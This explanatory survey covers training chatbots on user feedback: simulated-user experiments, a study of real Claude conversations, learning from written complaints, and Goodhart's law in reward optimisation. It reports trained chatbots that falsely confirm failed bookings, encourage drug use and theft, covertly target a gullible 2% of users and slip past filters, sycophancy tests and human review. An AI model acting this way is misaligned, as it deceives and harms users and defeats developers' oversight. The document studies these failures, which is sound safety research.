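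The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated the reply's score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. For example, if the model assigned a 50% probability to a 6, 30% to a 7 and 20% to a 9, the reply scored 6.9.

They then ranked the conversations by average score, labelled the top sixteenth thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They used this indirect method because the models were very bad at following instructions to give thumbs only occasionally.

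The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide. It makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The new version of the chatbot then talked to more users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the original chatbot almost always behaved well and nobody had shown it examples of harmful replies. The ranking may help explain the change. It always selects a top sixteenth, so even when every reply is sensible, the ones that sound slightly more permissive get the thumbs up. The next version is trained on those replies, and its most permissive replies get the thumbs up in turn.

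### What the trained chatbots said

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

The 2025 conference version of the paper gives examples from the other settings. When a user asked for a restaurant table for an anniversary, the booking system returned an error and an instruction not to provide false information, but the chatbot said it had booked the table. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a break from the medicine. When asked whether violence is sometimes necessary in politics, the chatbot agreed and praised Stalin.

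The political result is the least surprising, because the chatbot often agreed with users even before training. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, because nobody outside the system can see that the booking failed. Even a careful user might give a thumbs up. She will find out at the restaurant, after her rating has entered the training data.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

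It is unrealistic to assume that every user in the therapy setting rewards encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers divided these users into two groups. Users they called "gameable" gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans, while the others preferred honest and supportive advice.

The chatbot also received notes about each user, similar to the memories some commercial chatbots store. For gameable users, the notes included traits such as depending too much on the chatbot's advice. The other users' notes described them as independent.

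Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank. If 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 were gameable, that would be 10 million people.

A chatbot trained with 10% gameable users gave opposite advice to two versions of a simulated user that differed only in the notes about him. In both, he was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. When the notes said he depended on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the drug. When they said he was willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it urged him not to and suggested exercise or meditation.

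In another experiment, the notes gave users' favourite colours instead of mentioning gullibility. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour as its cue. It learned this faster than it had learned from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the original model was especially careful with people described as gullible.

The researchers also tried removing the notes. When the opening messages gave only faint clues, the chatbot struggled to tell gameable users from the others in one exchange but managed it in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on what users said later, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

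In these extra experiments, half of the users were gameable, which makes it much easier to target them. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any clue that is more common among them than among other users meets that condition. When 2% are gameable, the odds are 1 to 49 before any clue, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

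The notes easily met this requirement because the researchers wrote dependent traits only for gameable users. It is less clear whether a chatbot could identify a 2% minority from faint clues in conversation. A commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have enough information, but this experiment did not test that.

### Why ratings and safety tests can look normal

Suppose the 2% rate honest advice 3 out of 10 and encouragement 9, while everyone else rates the chatbot 7 either way. When the chatbot starts encouraging the 2%, the average rating rises from 6.92 to 7.04. A developer would see a small improvement, and the people receiving the worst advice would be among the most satisfied.

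Reading conversations at random may not help much either. If one conversation in 50 concerns a temptation of this kind and 2% of the users in those conversations are gameable, one conversation in 2,500 is affected. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no affected ones.

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained chatbots two of the sycophancy tests described in the previous section and a test of how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. The scores often did not change, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

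These tests contain no notes about the user, so a chatbot that behaves badly only when the prompt mentions certain user traits can pass. A developer could add such traits to the test prompts, but would first have to guess which ones matter, and few people would think to check a trait such as liking the color red.

Despite the low scores, the harmful behaviour extended beyond the exact training situations. For example, a chatbot trained in the advice setting also made false claims about bookings.

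Another possible check is to read the chatbot's reasoning. The researchers asked the therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write its reasons before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet only one of 20 answers advised him against it. Training had not involved written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, and they got only vague motives from the chatbot until they pressed it hard.

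### Safety data and filtering

The first remedy was to mix existing safety data into every round of training. The researchers took two public datasets in which people had compared replies for safety, and they labelled the preferred replies as good and the rejected ones as bad. Even when this data made up 75% of the training set, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

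Adding the safety data improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would think the remedy had worked. The safety data probably contained few conversations like the therapy ones, so the chatbot could learn to behave well in ordinary conversations and still encourage gameable users.

For the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations that were about to receive a thumbs up and removed the harmful ones. The team tried four versions of this filter. Two used a yes-or-no verdict, one of them with a list of written principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth added the harmful conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

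In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A false confirmation is easy to expose, but this user might never learn that the booking system had failed.

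The filter still let through many replies that hid the error, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding it counted as deception. It also missed many of the chatbot's attempts to steer users in the advice setting.

The problem was different in therapy and politics. The filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder, but the chatbot still learned to produce replies that the filter would have removed. If the most permissive of the acceptable replies always get the thumbs up, training still pushes the chatbot towards permissiveness, and it may not stop at the filter's limit. The fourth version was meant to counter this pressure, but it did not solve the problem either.

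An audience member asked Carroll whether a developer could identify gameable users and exclude their feedback. He had no firm answer. Excluding their feedback could help in therapy conversations if the developer identified them correctly, since the reward for encouragement would disappear. It would not help with bookings, where almost anyone might approve of a false confirmation.

### What the simulation can and cannot establish

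The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate users when it is trained on their approval, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking system always failed, and users who took a risk enjoyed it, which the team admits is unrealistic. They also wrote the preference for bad advice into the gameable users' instructions, so the results are not evidence that real people have that preference.

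Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough. This reasonably answers the objection that most people are sensible, but the minority must also be identifiable and give enough feedback for the chatbot to learn from. Every conversation in the simulation received a rating, whereas only about one reply in a thousand on Meta AI received a heart.

The experiment also used little besides simulated approval as a reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined user feedback with other rewards. Such rewards might prevent the worst advice, although the safety data in this experiment did not. The team did not test combining rewards.

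The chatbots were small by commercial standards. Harmful behaviour also emerged in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so it was not unique to Llama. A larger model might be harder to train into giving obviously bad advice, but it might also be better at identifying users who would welcome it.

GPT-4o-mini measured the harm and also did the filtering. It tended to miss encouragement to overeat or overspend unless its input showed that the user was gullible. The team estimated that, in tests where the notes did not mention gullibility, measured harm could reach only about 85% even if every reply was harmful.

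### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related behaviour in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a system that classifies and summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. A transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms, which they call disempowerment potential.

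One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of the human grade. That standard is lenient, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for all conversations except those humans graded severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' claims that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would mean 76,000 severe cases.

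Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

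### How users rated these conversations

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users pressed thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subjects, so the result is not simply due to users rating personal conversations higher than coding ones.

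Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. A user who still holds a false belief has no reason to press thumbs down. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, but the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

Part of the higher approval may come from how the researchers defined the categories. A conversation counted as a severe case of handing over moral judgement if, for example, the user said they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Someone who says that is likely to press thumbs up whatever Claude replies. This is less of a problem for the distorted beliefs category, which the researchers defined by what Claude said.

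Users also rated only the conversation they had. Someone who liked a reply that confirmed a conspiracy theory might have liked a careful answer just as much. To find out, the researchers would have needed to assign users different replies at random, as Cheng and colleagues did when they tested flattering advice.

These conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave feedback, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

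The study tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not train a model on the thumbs ratings. The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite the three kinds of harm and kept the 360 that most often produced harmful replies. They then used the reward model for best-of-N selection, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

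Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of harmful ones. This reward model therefore did not have the clear preference for harmful replies that the thumbs ratings seemed to show, but it did not protect users from them either. A small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed because the labels were noisy. The model that judged the replies sometimes labeled identical advice differently when one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

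## Feedback written in chat logs: a dispute over how much it can teach

Users rarely click a heart or thumb, and a thumbs-down doesn't show the developer what was wrong. Users also type complaints, corrections and thanks during a conversation, and these messages often identify the problem. Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on replies revised to address users' complaints. Compared with models trained on replies written without the complaints, these models mostly did better on a test of short questions and always did worse on a test of long ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, answered that complaints are useful but that the language models used as judges often fail to recognise the improvement. They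 showed that a complaint helps a model repair the reply it was about, but not that training on complaints leads to better replies for other users.

### What users write after a reply

Both teams use categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's earlier paper, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). Suppose a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and gets 900 words.

| Kind of feedback | What the user might write next |
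|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Write an essay of at least 2,000 words" |
| Pointing out an error | "That's not what I asked for" |
| Correcting the error | "This is 900 words, I said 2,000" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure that's long enough?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

The first four count as negative. The 2024 work extracted more than 170,000 examples of feedback from chat logs and trained models on them.

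Researchers using these categories can disagree even about whether a message is positive or negative. Liu and colleagues treat a request for information missing from the reply as a complaint. *WildReward*, which trained a response ranker on the WildChat logs, treats a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because the user is engaged. A question about how long a recipe's sauce keeps could therefore count against the recipe in one dataset and in its favour in another.

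Estimates of the frequency of feedback vary just as widely. In the *WildReward* sample, 18% of follow-up messages expressed a verdict. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, applied broader categories to the same logs, and by their figures about 38% of follow-ups contained feedback. Liu and colleagues reviewed conversations manually and found feedback in more than half of the later messages.

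### Finding feedback automatically

Public logs hold too many conversations to label by hand, so researchers ask a language model to find the feedback. To test this, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The others came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected from a website where people try out and compare models.

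GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% did contain feedback. By the same figures, about 67% of all the messages contained feedback, so picking messages at random would have been slightly more precise.

The detector's error rate is uncertain because the published results conflict. Its accuracy is 42% when it only has to identify whether a message contains feedback, but 55% when it also has to distinguish praise from complaints. Accuracy cannot be higher on the harder task if both use the same labels, since every correct answer to the harder task is also correct for the easier one. The results for the harder task are also poor, because only 30% of the messages that the detector labelled as complaints were complaints.

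Liu and colleagues used this detector to select their training data, so many of the "complaints" in that data may have been new requests. Revising the previous reply to address a new request could make a good reply worse. Their disappointing results may be due to the detector's errors as well as the limits of users' feedback.

### What users praise and punish

Liu and colleagues also compared 1,000 messages that led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each log. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic, according to an automatic classifier. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. On LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to break its rules.

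Praise also depended on the kind of task. On WildChat, 55% of the requests that led to praise called for creativity, compared with 24% of random requests, and 13% called for technical accuracy, compared with 22%. A reward model trained on praise could therefore score well by recognising creative requests, just as P[Love] could by recognising the end of a conversation.

Complaints, like hearts on Meta AI, are biased against justified refusals. Refusals made up under 3% of replies in the logs, and Liu and colleagues found them no more common before complaints than elsewhere. *WildReward* shows that ignoring refusals would still leave some labels wrong. Its pipeline used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final 186,000.

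With these corrections, the smaller of the two *WildReward* rankers scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without them. A few hundred labels had such a large effect because few other examples in the data could have taught the ranker when a refusal is right. But the corrections also made the ranker worse at handling harmless requests. Its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on these requests, a drop that *WildReward* does not discuss.

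### Training on the content of complaints

Because of the problems with praise, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the original reply and the complaint, and asked for a better reply. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to answer the original request with the better reply.

GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in the logs, so its replies would be better even if the complaints were useless. For comparison, the team had it answer the same requests without seeing the original reply or the complaint. It also answered randomly chosen requests. Each training set contained 20,000 conversations. The team trained two more models using only users' praise and complaints about the logged replies, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the method from the simulated-user experiments.

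The team tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table gives the results for training on WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged replies, with verdicts only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
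| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the complaint. Using it raised the MT-Bench scores by about half a point but lowered the WildBench scores by 4.6 points for Vicuna and 19.9 for Mistral, leaving Vicuna below its original score. With LMSYS data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly, left Mistral's unchanged, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

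Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request. Their training examples make this plausible. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. The training example pairs the revised, vegan recipe with the original request, which did not mention vegan food, so the model learns to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe.

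### The case that the judges are at fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether complaints help a model fix a particular reply. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise each reply with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the complaint, then judged whether each revision had addressed it.

| Revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
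|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The team then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. It preferred the uninformed revision more often, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B. The rest were ties.

The judge may be right to prefer an uninformed revision if both versions fix the problem. The team therefore looked only at cases where the informed revision had fixed the problem and the uninformed one had not. Even then, the judge chose the informed revision in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of 274 for Qwen3-8B.

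They think a judge tends to miss errors it could not have found on its own. To test this, they used Gemini 3 Flash to judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with a complaint had fixed a planted error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but in 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without a complaint also changed style more often, and the team argues the judge rewards this polish.

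If this is right, model judges would be worst at detecting the improvements that come from complaints with the most new information. That would affect how developers evaluate user feedback in general.

### How well the argument holds up

The test's design partly explains the higher fix rates on real data. The informed model reads the user's complaint, and the judge then checks whether the revision made the change the user asked for. A model that has read the complaint should make that change more often, even if the user was wrong.

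The judge's verdicts on fixes also agreed poorly with human checks. On 63 real examples, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge and the human each marked 60% of cases as fixed, roughly the average of the four rates in the table, they would agree on 52% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64%.

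These same verdicts determined which cases the informed revision should have won, so the 34% and 54% figures are unreliable. But mislabelled cases are unlikely to explain the whole result. The judge chose the uninformed revision in 63% of the 215 cases. If it had always picked the better revision, about 63% of the cases would have to be mislabelled.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence. The team had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code, so they knew what was wrong with each answer. Kappa was 0.81. Seeing a complaint that explained the fix raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from about 50% to about 80%. The same model wrote the complaints, so they were always accurate in this experiment.

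The judge did better on the planted errors. When only the informed revision had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision in 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. Its mistakes don't fully explain its preference for uninformed revisions. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the uninformed revision in 38% of all 2,000 pairs and the informed one in 27%. Correcting its verdicts in the 205 cases where only the informed revision fixed the error would change those figures to 34% and 32%, which is roughly a tie.

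Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A language model judged that 47.9% of the real feedback did, and the team excluded the rest as personal preference, giving the request for a vegan recipe as an example. Liu and colleagues did not filter their data this way, so each team may be right about the feedback it used.

The largest gap in the argument is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a model revising a reply can see the complaint, while a trained model or ranker has to do well on a new user's request before anyone has complained. The judge's bias also doesn't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues. In one comparison, they showed the complaint to the reward model that acted as judge, and it still preferred GPT-4o-mini's revisions over its fresh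 replies less than half the time, in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases. Without the complaint, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

A direct test would repeat Liu and colleagues' training using only complaints that apply to everyone and that people have checked. The test questions would need answers that can be graded without relying on a model's preferences, such as code that either runs correctly or fails.

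### Why the wording matters more than the verdict

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the complaint revealed about a planted error. The table shows how many percentage points each version of the complaint added to the share of errors fixed.

| What the complaint said | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix the error | +9.3 | +31.6 |
| What the problem was | +6.3 | +16.7 |
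| Only that the reply was wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |

A bare "wrong" gives about the same information as a thumbs-down, and it produced about a third of the benefit. It tells a model that a long reply failed but not which part to change. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same problem. It can only solve it by comparing many good and bad replies, and it may learn to reward a feature, such as tone, that happens to differ between them.

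The wording also helps developers decide which complaints to ignore. A developer can't tell from a thumbs down whether a refusal was rude, mistaken or merely unwelcome, but if the user writes "stop lecturing me and tell me how to pick the lock", the developer or a filtering model can judge whether the complaint is fair.

### Filtering the logs and rewriting the replies

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also rewrote replies to address users' complaints. They used Direct Preference Optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of original replies and their rewrites. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's preferences from that user's earlier conversations. With the summary, the model can learn to suggest vegan recipes to users who usually want vegan food, rather than to everyone.

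The team compared this with the same procedure using rewrites made without the complaint. OpenAI's o3 judged each model's replies against ChatGPT's original ones.

| Model | Preferred over ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

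Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites of any kind. The complaint added 5.7 points when the judge considered what the particular user wanted, but at most about one point on the two general tests of instruction-following. This fits the view that much written feedback concerns personal preference.

Jin and colleagues relied heavily on filtering. They discarded a rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original, and removed pairs that suggested a vague or poor request. With these filters, training on complaints improved the model by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the general ones, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. But if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about model judges, a filter of this kind also discards some real fixes because the reward model wrongly scores them below the original.

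Another weakness of the experiment is that it paired users' feedback with replies they had never seen. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team kept the users' messages but replaced the chatbot's replies with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint that an essay was too short, for example, may not apply to Llama's version.

*WildReward* took a simpler approach, leaving out neutral messages and reducing each of the others to a grade from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The wording of the messages helped to assign and check the grades, but the ranker learned only the grade. The larger ranker beat all eight conventional reward models it was compared with at choosing correct answers over more polished wrong ones. It was weaker than several of them at predicting people's general preferences.

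The team then used a *WildReward* ranker to choose the best and worst of eight replies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated during training. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 when a conventional reward model chose the replies. This is better than Liu and colleagues achieved with verdicts alone. One likely reason is that Liu's models learned directly from old logged replies, whereas the ranker could score new replies from the model in training.

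### Learning from the next message without a score

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without both grades and a reward model. Their method compares the probability that a language model gives to each word of a reply before and after it reads the user's next message. For each word or word fragment, the training signal is

log(probability after reading the message ÷ probability before).

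In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a 60% probability before reading the complaint and 3% after. The signal for the comma is log(0.03 ÷ 0.6), or about −3, so training makes the model less likely to continue the sentence. The probability of "YES" barely changes, so its signal is near zero. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

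The model also learns little from unrelated follow-up messages, such as an arithmetic question after an email draft, because they barely change the probabilities. The team illustrated this with a small set of examples. In a larger test, they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones from WildChat.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
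|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and the team gives no margins of error. Choosing conversations with feedback gave better results on every test, so the built-in filter does not replace this selection. Results also varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult requests.

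Kleine Buening and colleagues show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden preferences of the user who wrote the message. Those preferences may not include accuracy. Suppose a user insists that a correct answer is mistaken and the model gives in, as some early assistants did when asked "Are you sure?" Once the model has read the objection, it assigns the correct words a lower probability, and training then makes it less likely to use them next time.

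Qwen3-8B's score on a standard test of common misconceptions did not change after training, but the test does not include users who push back. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, so that the model could disregard a bad complaint before learning from it.

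## Why a signal stops tracking quality once it is optimised

Developers choose a signal because it correlates with quality in the replies their chatbot already gives. Optimising for the signal changes the mix of replies, because the system then picks or writes more of whatever scores highly, and the correlation may not hold in the new mix.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure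 is wrong by a very large amount.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Form | What goes wrong | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses whatever separates the score from the goal | Chai's ranker with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention |
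| Extremal | Optimisation leads to unusual replies, where the old relationship no longer holds | Version 12 of Meta's character chatbots pleased the reward model but not users |
| Causal | The system produces something that accompanies the goal without bringing it about | Meta AI learned to say "bye" because contented users put hearts on farewells |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Some people set out to make BlenderBot misbehave, so their feedback was misleading |

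The regressional form is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The extremal form has two sources, which need different remedies. A reward model may learn too simple a rule from too narrow a range of data. For example, it may learn that longer replies are better because its data included no very long ones. More varied data can correct this. The relationship between the measure and quality may also change at the extremes, so a rule that was right for ordinary replies is wrong for extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

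### Two worked examples

If the score and quality of replies, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are jointly normal (a bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions) with correlation r, then replies with a score of s have an average quality of r × s. Best-of-N selection picks the reply with the highest of N scores, so the expected quality of its choice is r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

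That maximum keeps growing as the number of candidates rises, but more and more slowly. With r = 0.5, going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.37 to expected quality, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.29. Extra candidates never make the choice worse on average.

Now suppose 1% of candidates carry a feature that always wins the ranking and has a quality of −2, such as a confident false claim that users enjoy and can't check. The other 99% behave as before. The chance that none of the N candidates is flawed is 0.99ᴺ, so expected quality is

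0.99ᴺ × 0.5 × (expected maximum of N draws) − 2 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ).

| N | Expected maximum | Quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed reply wins | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 3.9% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 7.7% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 14.9% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 47.4% | −0.33 |

Doubling N from 4 to 8 raises quality by 0.18 through better ordinary winners and lowers it by 0.10 through flawed ones. Doubling it again to 16 adds 0.15 and subtracts 0.19. The benefit of each doubling shrinks, while the chance of drawing a flawed reply at first nearly doubles, so the losses eventually exceed the gains. Although the score keeps rising as N grows, quality peaks at N = 9 and falls below its starting level at around N = 45.

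A developer would have little warning. If flawed replies score 4, which only about one in 30,000 ordinary replies reaches, the correlation between score and quality across all replies is still 0.38. Someone who reads 100 random replies has a 37% chance of seeing no flawed ones.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a noisy score. Discounting corrects the developer's expectations of quality, but if all the scores are equally noisy, it shrinks them by the same proportion and the same reply still ranks first. The flawed reply in the second example also still ranks first.

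### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment needed a very large number of judgements, so in place of human judges they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

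To say how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model, which also serves as the drift penalty in many training methods. For best-of-N selection it has a simple formula. Take a reply that scores higher than a share u of all replies. Selection makes it N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to appear. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies, which comes to

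log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Large increases in N therefore move the system only moderately further.

Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the team found that the gold score under best-of-N selection followed

d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at N = 64, the gains would be gone at N ≈ 890,000. The decline in the worked example is far steeper. A curve of this kind with its peak at N = 9 would return to the start at about N = 500, rather than 45, presumably because real reward models seldom have a flaw that wins every time.

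The team chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed far more divergence than best-of-N selection to achieve the same gain, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. Normally distributed noise alone cannot cause a decline, as the first worked example shows, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form.

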